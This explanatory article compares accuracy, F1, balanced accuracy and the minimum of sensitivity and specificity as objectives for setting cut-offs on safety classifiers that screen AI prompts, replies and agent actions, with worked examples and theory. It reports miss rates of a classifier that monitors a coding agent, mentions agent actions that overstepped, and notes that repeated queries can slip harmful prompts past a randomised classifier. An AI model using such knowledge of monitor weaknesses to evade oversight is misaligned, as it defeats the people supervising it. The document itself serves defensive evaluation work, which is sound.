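# Which metric a safety classifier should optimise: accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy, or the minimum of sensitivity and specificity

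## What do the four metrics measure?

A safety classifier labels material as harmful or benign. The material may be a prompt to an AI model, the model's reply, or an action that an AI agent is about to take. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such classifiers as a primary layer of defence around language models from OpenAI and other companies. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, separately scores their verdicts on the prompt, the model's written reasoning and the final response. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, checks shell commands and other risky actions before they run, instead of a person approving them.

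Some classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy. These classifiers never see the policy and have to infer it from the examples. Others, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are language models that read the policy along with the material and reason about whether the material violates it. Both kinds are scored the same way, based only on which cases the classifier flags and which cases are really harmful.

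A classifier can let a harmful case through or flag a benign one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Developers often manage this trade-off by maximising a single metric, such as accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy, or the lower of sensitivity and specificity ("the minimum", for short). All four range from 0 to 1, and a perfect classifier scores 1 on each, but on the same classifier and test set they can peak at four different settings.

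### Counts and rates

Scoring a classifier requires a test set, a collection of cases whose true labels people have already decided. A harmful case is a *positive* and a benign case is a *negative*. The terms are familiar from medical testing, and recent papers on guardrails (another name for safety classifiers), such as *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), use them the same way. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful and 900 benign prompts, and the classifier flags 70 of the harmful ones and 30 of the benign ones. Each prompt then falls into one of four categories, depending on its true label and whether the classifier flagged it.

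| | Harmful (100) | Benign (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 true positives (TP) | 30 false positives (FP) |
| Passed | 30 false negatives (FN) | 870 true negatives (TN) |

*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 70 of 100, or 0.70. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall or the true-positive rate (TPR), and Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) also lists the names "power" and "probability of detection". *Specificity*, or the true-negative rate (TNR), is the share of benign cases that pass, here 870 of 900, or 0.967. Many papers instead report the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 70 of 100, or 0.70. It equals sensitivity in this example only because there are as many false positives as false negatives, 30 of each.

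*Prevalence*, written π, is the share of harmful cases in a test set or in live traffic. In the example it is 0.10. Sensitivity and specificity each concern one class only, so neither depends on π, and a developer can measure them on entirely separate collections. Anthropic did. It took the false-positive rate of its Claude Code classifier from 10,000 real actions in its employees' sessions, and the miss rate from another collection of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped. A later and larger test, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives sensitivity alone: the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 0.89. (Human testers who saw the same commands stopped 143.)

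Precision mixes the two classes, because flags come from both:

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)(1−TNR))

When dangerous and harmless actions are collected separately, calculating precision requires an assumption about how common dangerous actions are. In Anthropic's first set of tests, the complete system had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.004. Those rates would give a precision of 0.96 if one action in ten were dangerous, but 0.17 if one in a thousand were, in which case most flags would be false alarms.

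### Scores, cut-offs and the ROC curve

Many classifiers produce a score before they produce a label. *TWGuard* (2026) describes this for Llama Guard, a family of guardrail models from Meta. The model's answer begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as a score between 0 and 1. The builder then sets a *cut-off* and flags every case that scores above it. Lowering the cut-off can only add flags, which raise sensitivity when they fall on harmful cases and lower specificity when they fall on benign ones.

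Each cut-off therefore yields one pair of sensitivity and specificity, called the *operating point*. The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") shows all the operating points of one classifier, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. It starts at (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply near the left edge because the classifier can catch many harmful cases while flagging few benign ones. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020), in *cutpointr*, point out that the curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases. For example, if all scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring them would change the cut-offs but not the curve.

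They also note that any metric built from the four counts has a value at every point of the curve. At a fixed prevalence, each of the four metrics therefore ranks the same set of points. Summaries of a whole curve do not rank its points. *TWGuard*, for instance, reports the area under a precision-recall curve because that area does not depend on a cut-off, which also means a builder cannot use it to choose one.

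Some classifiers have no adjustable cut-off, but changing the prompt or adding a second check can still move their operating point. The fast first stage of Anthropic's action classifier outputs yes or no in a single token (a short chunk of text), and its prompt ends with an instruction to err towards blocking. That stage had a false-positive rate of 8.5% (specificity 0.915) and missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions (sensitivity 0.934). A second stage re-examines the actions the first one flags, using the same prompt except for a final instruction to reason carefully. With both stages, the false-positive rate was 0.4% (specificity 0.996) and the miss rate was 17% (sensitivity 0.83).

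### The four formulas

| Metric | In counts | In sensitivity, specificity and prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | π·TPR + (1−π)·TNR |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 2π·TPR / (π(1+TPR) + (1−π)(1−TNR)) |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ · (TP/(TP+FN) + TN/(TN+FP)) | (TPR + TNR) / 2 |
| Minimum | the lower of TP/(TP+FN) and TN/(TN+FP) | min(TPR, TNR) |

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly. The right-hand form, which *OptimalCutpoints* (López-Ratón, Rodríguez-Álvarez and colleagues, 2014) lists as "efficiency", is an average of sensitivity and specificity, each weighted by its class's share of the cases. With 900 benign prompts out of 1,000, specificity has nine times the weight of sensitivity. The example classifier's accuracy is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.967 = 0.94.

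*Balanced accuracy* is the average of TPR and TNR, 0.833 in the example. Its formula does not include prevalence. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that it equals ordinary accuracy when a test set is half harmful and half benign. It is also a rescaled version of Youden's J, an older statistic from medical testing defined as TPR + TNR − 1. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so whatever maximises one maximises the other, and advice in the medical literature about the "Youden index" applies unchanged to balanced accuracy.

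*F1*, the main metric usually reported for guardrail models, is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of two values than a plain average is. For example, a classifier with perfect precision and a sensitivity of 0.50 has an F1 of 0.667, while the plain average would be 0.75. In counts, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). As shares of the whole test set, TP is π·TPR, FN is π(1−TPR) and FP is (1−π)(1−TNR), where π is the proportion of positive examples. Substituting these gives F1 = 2π·TPR / [π(1+TPR) + (1−π)(1−TNR)]. Hardt and Recht give the same formula with the numerator and denominator divided by π.

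F1 ignores true negatives, as Collot and colleagues stress, even though specificity appears in that expression. If we add 9,000 harmless prompts to the example test set and the classifier passes every one, specificity rises to 0.997 and prevalence falls to 0.01. These changes cancel, and F1 stays at 0.70 because TP, FP and FN have not changed. Accuracy rises from 0.94 to 0.994.

F1 is also the only one of the four metrics that depends on which class is treated as positive. If the benign prompts are the positive class, the example classifier has 870 true positives, 30 false positives and 30 false negatives, so its F1 is 0.967 instead of 0.70. Readers can hardly interpret an F1 score without knowing which class is positive.

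The *minimum* is the lower of sensitivity and specificity. It has no common name in machine learning, but López-Ratón and colleagues include it among 34 criteria for setting the cut-off of a medical test, as "MaxSpSe", which chooses the cut-off that maximises min{Sp, Se}. The example classifier scores 0.70, which is its sensitivity. Its specificity is 0.967 and could fall to 0.70 without changing the score.

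The same list contains a criterion with a similar name, "Minimax", which minimises the larger of the two error rates. It measures each error as a share of all cases: π(1−TPR) for misses and (1−π)(1−TNR) for false alarms. The minimum of sensitivity and specificity instead depends on the error rate within each class. On the example test set the classifier makes 30 errors of each kind, so the two rates are equal under Minimax, even though it misclassifies 30% of the harmful cases and only 3.3% of the benign ones.

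### Three meanings of "optimise"

Optimising a metric can mean using it to set a cut-off, to choose between finished classifiers, or to guide an automatic search or training run. The formula is the same in each case, but what can be adjusted to improve the score differs.

Setting a cut-off picks a point on the classifier's ROC curve without changing the classifier. The simplest procedure Thiele and Hirschfeld describe is to compute the metric at every possible cut-off on a labelled sample and keep the best one. López-Ratón and colleagues show how much the criterion matters, using a blood test for coronary artery disease in 141 hospital patients. Requiring a sensitivity of at least 0.95 gave a cut-off of 22 micrograms per litre, which identified 96% of the patients with the disease but cleared only 38% of those without it. Making sensitivity and specificity as equal as possible gave a cut-off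 of 38, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 67%. Requiring a specificity of at least 0.95 raised the cut-off to 54.

Choosing between finished classifiers means comparing fixed operating points, and the candidates may have no adjustable score. Collot and colleagues consider "judges", which are language models or people who label the outputs of other models. Balanced accuracy needs only the judges' yes-or-no labels. They argue for a single number because comparing sensitivity and specificity separately often produces no winner, with one judge more sensitive and the other more specific. If one classifier has higher sensitivity *and* higher specificity than another on the same test set, all four metrics rank it higher, so the choice of metric doesn't matter. The metrics can disagree only when one classifier has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity. That trade-off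 may or may not exist between two finished classifiers, though it nearly always exists between two cut-offs on the same ROC curve.

In an automatic search, the metric also influences which candidates are created. *SeaEvo* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical loop. The system keeps an archive of candidate programs and their scores, a language model writes a new candidate based on selected entries, an evaluator scores it, and the system adds the result to the archive. One of its tasks is to improve a program that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and the score to maximise is F1 with "unsafe" as the positive class. In such a loop, only the metric determines how bad a missed attack is compared with a blocked question. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) argues that when prompts for screening scientific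 abstracts are optimised, the metric has to specify how to balance wrongful exclusions against wrongful inclusions, because the optimiser works against examples and a metric, "not against a vague instruction".

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, shows how optimising balanced accuracy can change the two rates. Its developers ran an automatic prompt optimiser on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with balanced accuracy as the objective. On 831 test entries that the optimiser never saw, balanced accuracy rose from 0.702 to 0.761. The false-positive rate fell from 0.468 to 0.224, but the share of bad citations that the model caught also fell, from 0.871 to 0.746. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, so the new prompt scored higher because the false-positive rate fell by more than the detection rate did. Checking citations is not a safety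 task, but the same trade-off applies to safety classifiers. If the objective had been sensitivity alone, the new prompt would have scored lower than the original.

The usual gradient-based training methods need a measure that changes smoothly, but a label flips from "pass" to "flag" in one jump. Most training runs therefore minimise a smooth substitute, and the developer uses the metric to choose which version to keep. *A Minimax Probability Machine for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures* (2021) is one exception. It builds a training method around F-beta, a generalisation of F1 that can give sensitivity more or less weight relative to precision.

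### The four cut-offs

The full comparison uses the test set of 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. One classifier scores every prompt, and its builder tries four cut-offs, from cut-off 1, which flags the fewest prompts, to cut-off 4, which flags the most. The worked example above used cut-off 2. Bold marks the best value of each metric.

| Cut-off | True positives | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Minimum |
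|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.000 | **0.950** | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.967 | 0.940 | **0.700** | 0.833 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 85 | 135 | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.531 | 0.850 | **0.85** |
| 4 | 97 | 225 | 0.97 | 0.750 | 0.772 | 0.460 | **0.860** | 0.75 |

Accuracy is highest at cut-off 1, F1 at cut-off 2, the minimum of sensitivity and specificity at cut-off 3, and balanced accuracy at cut-off 4. The classifier, its scores and the prompts are the same in every row.

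The four metrics lead to very different errors. A builder who maximises accuracy lets 50 of the 100 harmful prompts through and blocks no benign ones. Maximising F1 lets 30 harmful prompts through and blocks 30 benign ones, and maximising the minimum of sensitivity and specificity lets 15 through and blocks 135. Maximising balanced accuracy lets only 3 through but blocks 225 benign prompts, a quarter of the total. The choices under accuracy and balanced accuracy each depend on a difference of only 0.01. Moving from cut-off 1 to cut-off 2 catches 20 more harmful prompts but lowers accuracy by 0.01. Moving from cut-off 3 to cut-off 4 raises balanced accuracy by 0.01, although it blocks another 90 benign prompts to catch 12 more harmful ones.

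## Where does each metric set the cut-off?

A metric's *exchange rate* is the number of points of sensitivity needed to offset one more point of false-positive rate (FPR). Lowering a cut-off improves the metric if it adds more sensitivity than that for each point of FPR. In the example, moving from cut-off 3 to cut-off 4 raised sensitivity by 12 points and FPR by 10, a gain of 1.2 points of sensitivity per point of FPR. That was enough to raise balanced accuracy, which has an exchange rate of 1, but accuracy fell because its exchange rate on that test set is 9.

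### Exchange rates

Accuracy weights sensitivity by the prevalence π and specificity by 1−π, so its exchange rate is (1−π)/π. On an ROC plot, operating points with the same accuracy lie on a straight line with this slope. *Performance Evaluation in Machine Learning* (Flach, 2019) gives the slope as the ratio of negative to positive examples. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, so its lines have a slope of 1 at any prevalence.

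For F1, take the formula in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, hold the score at some value F, and solve for sensitivity:

TPR = F/(2−F) · [1 + FPR·(1−π)/π]

This is again a straight line, with slope F(1−π)/(π(2−F)). The slope is accuracy's exchange rate multiplied by F/(2−F), which is below 1 for any imperfect classifier. At a prevalence of 0.10, the slope is 2.7 when F1 is 0.46 and 4.8 when F1 is 0.70, and it approaches 9 as F1 approaches 1. The higher a classifier's F1, the more its sensitivity must rise to offset a given increase in the false-alarm rate.

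The minimum of sensitivity and specificity has no fixed exchange rate between the two, because the trade-off changes where they are equal. While sensitivity is lower, any gain in it raises the score, however many benign cases the classifier flags. Once specificity is lower, the score falls with any further loss of specificity, even if sensitivity improves.

### From exchange rates to probabilities

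A builder can turn these exchange rates into rules about individual cases. Lowering the cut-off slightly adds a small group of cases with nearly the same score. The slope of the ROC curve at that point is the group's share of all harmful cases divided by its share of all benign cases. Multiplying the slope by π/(1−π) gives the odds that a case in the group is harmful. At the cut-off that maximises accuracy, the slope equals accuracy's exchange rate, (1−π)/π, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the probability of harm is 1/2. Substituting the other exchange rates gives the other rules.

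| Metric | Exchange rate | Flag a case if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (1−π)/π | its probability of harm is above 1/2 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | its probability of harm is above π |
| F1 | F(1−π)/(π(2−F)) | its probability of harm is above half the best achievable F1 |
| Minimum | 0, then infinite | its score is above the point where sensitivity equals specificity |

The F1 rule is the least obvious, but it can be confirmed by counting. F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the harmful cases in the test set and the cases flagged. If the classifier flags another *n* cases, of which *a* are harmful, the numerator grows by 2*a* and the denominator by *n*. F1 therefore rises only if 2*a*/*n* is larger than the current F1, which means the share of harmful cases in the new group must exceed half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*,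 prove the rule with a similar argument, comparing F1 with and without flagging a thin slice of cases.

F1 cannot exceed 1, so its best cut-off, which is half the highest achievable F1, is never above a probability of 0.5. On the same ranking of cases, a builder who maximises F1 therefore flags at least as many cases as one who maximises accuracy. F1 sets a higher cut-off than balanced accuracy when the best F1 is more than twice the prevalence, and a lower one when it is less.

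Under the F1 rule, whether a case is flagged also depends on the other cases in the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the F1-maximising classifier flags it. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the cut-off is about 1/3 and the same case is not flagged. A cut-off based on how bad each type of error is doesn't depend on the other cases.

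An experiment with artificial data shows how low the F1 cut-off can go when a classifier is weak. Di Martino, Hernández and colleagues (2013), in *A new framework for optimal classifier design*, generated 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives that overlapped heavily. Their F1-maximising classifier reached an F1 of only 0.34, which corresponds to a cut-off at a probability of about 0.17. It caught 78% of the positives, but only 21% of its flags were correct, and its accuracy was 0.72. The most accurate of the five classifiers they compared scored 0.906 and caught 0.8% of the positives. (Flagging nothing at all would have scored 0.909.)

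All the rules stated as probabilities assume that the scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 30% of cases with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Many scores look like probabilities but are not calibrated. Flach gives the example of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature of a case as independent evidence. It often ranks cases well, but its probability estimates are nearly always poor, so he advises estimating its cut-off from the ROC curve. The same caution applies to the probability that a guardrail model assigns to the word "unsafe". The exchange rates do not require calibration, since they concern only the operating points.

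### The rules on the four cut-offs

The four cut-offs divide the 1,000 example prompts into five groups.

| Prompts scoring | Harmful | Benign | ROC slope | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above cut-off 1 | 50 | 0 | infinite | 1.00 |
| Between cut-offs 1 and 2 | 20 | 30 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Between cut-offs 2 and 3 | 15 | 105 | 1.29 | 0.125 |
| Between cut-offs 3 and 4 | 12 | 90 | 1.2 | 0.118 |
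| Below cut-off 4 | 3 | 675 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Flagging a group raises accuracy if the group's slope is above 9, meaning more than half of it is harmful. Only the top group qualifies, so the best cut-off is 1. For balanced accuracy, the slope only has to be above 1, meaning more than 10% of the group is harmful. The next three groups also qualify, the last one narrowly, so the best cut-off is 4.

F1 is 0.667 at cut-off 1, so flagging the next group raises F1 only if its harmful share is above 0.333. Its share is 0.40, and flagging it raises F1 to 0.70. For the following group, the share would have to be above 0.35 but is only 0.125, so F1 is highest at cut-off 2.

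The minimum peaks at cut-off 3, where sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85. The groups on either side of that cut-off have similar harmful shares, 0.125 and 0.118, but flagging the first raises the minimum from 0.70 to 0.85, and flagging the second lowers it to 0.75. The shares are too close to explain these opposite effects. Flagging more groups raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and the minimum is set by sensitivity before the cut-off and by specificity after it.

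In a second example, with smooth scores, Di Martino and colleagues take 1,000 positives and 50,000 negatives whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, centred on 3 and 1. The best cut-off for accuracy is 3.96, which catches 170 positives with 78 false alarms. The best cut-off for F1 is 3.26, which catches 397 positives with 594 false alarms and lowers accuracy only from 0.982 to 0.977. Balanced accuracy is highest at 2.00, halfway between the two centres, with 841 positives caught and about 7,900 false alarms. On the probability scale, these cut-offs are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.02.

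The minimum also peaks at 2.00 in this example, because the two bell curves are mirror images. Their ROC curve is therefore symmetric about the descending diagonal, where sensitivity equals specificity, and has a slope of 1 where it crosses that diagonal. Balanced accuracy and the minimum then peak at the same cut-off. They peak at different cut-offs when one class's scores are more spread out than the other's.

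### Where sensitivity equals specificity

Along a continuous ROC curve, sensitivity rises from 0 to 1 while specificity falls from 1 to 0, so the two are equal at some point. Before that point the minimum is sensitivity, which is still rising, and after it the minimum is specificity, which is still falling. The minimum is therefore highest where they are equal. *Optimal threshold estimation for binary classifiers using game theory* (Sanchez, Brun and colleagues, 2017) derives the same point from a worst-case argument about unknown prevalence and misclassification costs.

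If a classifier produces only a few distinct scores, there may be no cut-off at which sensitivity equals specificity. Suppose the example classifier could operate only at cut-offs 1, 2 and 4. The highest minimum would be 0.75, at cut-off 4, where specificity is well below sensitivity. The builder could do better by choosing at random, for each prompt, whether to apply cut-off 2 or cut-off 4. Flach notes that choosing randomly between two classifiers can reach any point on the straight line between them on an ROC plot. Using cut-off 4 for 55% of prompts and cut-off 2 for the rest would bring both sensitivity and specificity to about 0.85.

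When a classifier produces only a few distinct scores, the cut-off with the highest minimum of sensitivity and specificity may not be the one where the two rates are closest. Suppose one cut-off has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97, and the next has 0.90 and 0.68. The first has the higher minimum (0.70 against 0.68), but the second has the smaller gap between the rates.

A classifier that outputs only labels has one operating point for each way of running it, rather than a curve. Anthropic's action classifier can run its fast first stage alone (sensitivity 0.934, specificity 0.915) or both stages together (0.83 and 0.996). Switching from both stages to the first alone adds about 1.28 points of sensitivity for each point of false positive rate, so balanced accuracy is higher with the first stage alone. The minimum of sensitivity and specificity is also higher, at 0.915 compared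 with 0.83. Accuracy is higher with both stages unless more than about 44% of actions are dangerous. Sending a random tenth of actions through both stages, and the rest through the first only, would make sensitivity and specificity equal at 0.923. That would raise the first stage's minimum by less than one point, and the sensitivities come from only 52 dangerous actions, so the change would hardly be worth making.

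Some cut-offs can be the best by the minimum but never by the other three metrics. An ROC curve measured on real data usually has dents, and a straight line across a dent passes above the points inside it. For accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1, points with the same score lie on a straight line, so a point strictly inside a dent can never be the best by any of them. It can be the best by the minimum if the dent lies where sensitivity and specificity are equal.

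### How general is the cut-off rule?

So far the classifier's scores have been fixed, and only the cut-off could vary. A separate body of theory covers the choice among all possible classifiers, assuming the true probability of harm is known for every case. For many metrics, the classifier that maximises the metric applies a cut-off to that probability.

*On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) proves that a simple two-step method is *consistent* for balanced accuracy under mild conditions, meaning that with enough data its score approaches the best any classifier could achieve. The method estimates each case's probability of being positive, then uses the data to set a cut-off.

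In 2014, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, extended the result to every metric that is a ratio of weighted sums of the four counts. Such a metric can be written as

(c₀ + c₁·TP + c₂·q) / (d₀ + d₁·TP + d₂·q)

where TP is true positives as a share of all cases and q is the share of cases flagged. If L is the best achievable value of the metric, the optimal cut-off is (d₂L − c₂)/(c₁ − d₁L). Accuracy has c₁ = 2, c₂ = −1 and d₁ = d₂ = 0, which gives 1/2. Balanced accuracy has c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −π, up to a common factor, which gives π. F1 has c₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, which gives L/2. As a check, Koyejo and colleagues built small artificial problems with ten kinds of case and tried all 1,024 possible classifiers on each. For all four metrics they plotted, including F1, the winner matched the predicted cut-off.

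The minimum is not a ratio of this kind, but *On the Statistical Consistency of Plug-in Classifiers for Non-decomposable Performance Measures* (Narasimhan, Vaish and Agarwal) covers a broader group, metrics that rise with both sensitivity and specificity, provided the probabilities vary continuously. In its simulations, classifiers with a cut-off chosen on held-out data approached the best possible score as the training set grew, while those with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 mostly did not. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (Yan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) shows that the best cut-off generally depends on the error counts it produces, so it solves an equation in which it appears on both sides. With F1, for example, the builder has to know the best F1 to find the cut-off that achieves it.

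Without the continuity condition, the best rule may not be a cut-off. Narasimhan and colleagues showed this for the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, with a counterexample that also works for the minimum. It has three kinds of case, making up 25%, 50% and 25% of the total, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 of being positive. Flagging only the 0.51 cases gives a sensitivity of 0.255 and a specificity of 0.755. Flagging the 0.50 cases as well swaps those numbers, so the best minimum from any cut-off is 0.255. Flagging only the 0.50 cases gives 0.50 for both rates, even though it leaves the cases most likely to be positive unflagged.

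Randomisation fixes the rule, because a classifier that flags every case of the top kind and a random half of the middle kind has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.505 each. Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, proved that one cut-off, plus a weighted coin flip for cases exactly at the cut-off, is always enough. Their theorem needs no assumption about the data and holds for any metric that never falls when the classifier corrects an error, including the minimum. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 do not need the coin flip, because their scores are the same whether the classifier flags or passes the cases exactly at the best cut-off.

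Flipping a coin for cases at the cut-off can raise the minimum of sensitivity and specificity considerably when many cases share that score. In one of Singh and Khim's examples, a third of cases are certainly negative, a third are certainly positive, and the remaining third are equally likely to be either. Without randomisation, the minimum is at most 0.667. Flipping a fair coin for the uncertain third raises it to 0.833.

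But a coin flip is a weakness in a safety classifier. Singh and Khim warn that users could repeat a query until they get the result they want. If the classifier flips a new fair coin each time, a harmful prompt at the cut-off has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. Singh and Khim also warn that a random classifier is harder to explain and debug, and may treat identical cases differently. A builder with coarse scores would usually do better to get finer ones than to flip a coin.

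Cut-off theory is also limited because it describes the best of all possible classifiers, while real training searches a restricted set, such as all linear classifiers. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example showing that the boundary of the linear classifier with the best F-measure can lie at quite a different angle from that of one trained in the standard way. Changing the cut-off shifts the boundary without rotating it, so no cut-off can recover the better classifier. The paper's alternative builds the metric into training by converting it into a weighted sum of errors, with weights that depend on the best achievable score. This matters to a team that trains its own classifier, but a team that only sets the cut-off of a finished classifier can use the simpler rules.

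### Six cut-off rules on medical images

*Comparison of thresholds for a convolutional neural network classifying medical images* (Rainio, Tamminen and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these rules. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on five datasets of 1,400 to 3,000 images each, covering head and neck cancer, brain tumours, COVID-19, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Half the images in each dataset were positive. They chose every cut-off on training data and measured the results on separate test images.

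One of the six rules is the default cut-off of 0.5. Youden's rule maximises balanced accuracy, and the equal-rates rule makes sensitivity and specificity as nearly equal as possible. The corner rule picks the point on the ROC curve nearest the top-left corner, where a perfect classifier would be. The other two rules favour sensitivity. The product rule maximises sensitivity × (specificity + 0.5), and the raised-corner rule picks the point nearest a target half a unit above the top-left corner. The table shows the reported percentages averaged over the five datasets.

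| Rule | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default 0.5 | 75.0 | 63.2 | 86.8 | 71.3 |
| Youden's | 76.9 | 77.7 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| Corner | 76.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Equal rates | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Product | 76.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Raised corner | 75.6 | 86.1 | 65.2 | 78.1 |

Because the datasets are balanced, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and a cut-off of 0.5 maximises both when scores are calibrated. But the default cut-off of 0.5 missed 37% of positives and had the lowest average accuracy. The network's scores were evidently not calibrated on new images, and choosing the cut-off from data corrected for much of this miscalibration.

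Youden's rule and the equal-rates rule gave almost the same results on average, as expected if the ROC curves were roughly symmetric. They differed most on the tuberculosis images, where Youden's rule gave a sensitivity of 73.6% and a specificity of 65.0%, and the equal-rates rule gave 68.4% and 69.8%. Based on the average rates for each dataset, the equal-rates rule had the higher minimum of sensitivity and specificity on all five datasets. Youden's rule had the higher balanced accuracy on only two, although it maximises balanced accuracy on the training data. The differences in balanced accuracy were at most 0.3 points, far smaller than the variation between test sets.

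The two rules that favour sensitivity produced the highest F1 because their exchange rates are close to that of F1. At a prevalence of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.78, the exchange rate for F1 is 0.64, so a false alarm counts for less than it does under balanced accuracy. At the operating points in the table, the rate is about 0.69 for the product rule and 0.54 for the raised-corner rule. Rainio and colleagues did not test a rule that maximises F1 directly, but these two approximate one.

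They also report *net benefit*, which they define for these datasets as true positives minus false positives, divided by the number of images. The default cut-off had the highest reported net benefit on four of the five datasets, but the figures do not fit the definition. When half the images are positive, net benefit defined this way equals accuracy minus 0.5, so it must rank the cut-offs as accuracy does. For the head and neck images, the default's accuracy of 76.6% implies a net benefit of 0.266, but the paper gives 0.291. The accuracy figures are more reliable because they agree with the reported sensitivities and specificities, and by accuracy, the default did worse than Youden's rule on every dataset.

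## How does the share of harmful cases change each metric's verdict?

The share of harmful cases in a test set often depends on how its builders found them. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) explain that in medicine, doctors commonly supply data on a limited number of patients and researchers then add healthy controls, so the number of controls determines the prevalence. If the classifier still flags the same fraction of each class, changing that number changes accuracy and F1 but not balanced accuracy or the minimum of sensitivity and specificity.

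### Same rates, different scores

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, hold sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90 while lowering prevalence from 0.5 to 0.001. The formulas give these scores along the way:

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.80 |
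| 0.1 | 0.890 | 0.471 | 0.593 | 0.850 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.899 | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.850 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.850 | 0.80 |

Accuracy moves in a straight line from sensitivity (when every case is harmful) to specificity (when none is). It rises in the table only because specificity is the higher of the two rates. If the rates are equal, as at cut-off 3 in the running example, accuracy is the same at every prevalence, a point that Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) make in *Mind your prevalence!*

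F1 falls as harmful cases become rarer, because there are fewer harmful cases to flag correctly and more benign cases to flag by mistake. In 10,000 cases, the classifier produces 4,000 correct flags and 500 false alarms at a prevalence of 0.5, but 8 correct flags and 999 false alarms at a prevalence of 0.001. Two published F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.59 may therefore describe the same classifier, tested at prevalences of 0.5 and 0.1.

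### Rebalancing the four cut-offs

Prevalence also affects which cut-off a builder selects. Suppose the builder of the example classifier adds 800 harmful prompts of the same kind as the first 100, so the test set has 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts. The added prompts don't change sensitivity or specificity at any cut-off. Bold marks the best value in each column.

| Cut-off | Accuracy, 10% harmful | Accuracy, 50% harmful | F1, 10% harmful | F1, 50% harmful | Balanced accuracy, both | Minimum, both |
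|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.950** | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.833 | **0.700** | 0.808 | 0.833 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.531 | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.85** |
| 4 | 0.772 | **0.860** | 0.460 | **0.874** | **0.860** | 0.75 |

Rebalancing the test set moves the best cut-off by F1 from 2 to 4, and the best by accuracy from 1 to 4. A builder who maximises F1 would block 30 of the 900 benign prompts after tuning on the original test set, and 225 of the same 900 after tuning on the rebalanced one. F1 at cut-off 1 stays at 0.667 because that cut-off produces no false alarms.

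Solving for the prevalence at which two cut-offs tie gives the full range over which each one is best:

| Metric | Cut-off 1 | Cut-off 2 | Cut-off 3 | Cut-off 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | below 14% | 14–44% | 44–45% | above 45% |
| F1 | below 8% | 8–34% | 34–36% | above 36% |
| Balanced accuracy | never | never | never | always |
| Minimum | never | never | always | never |

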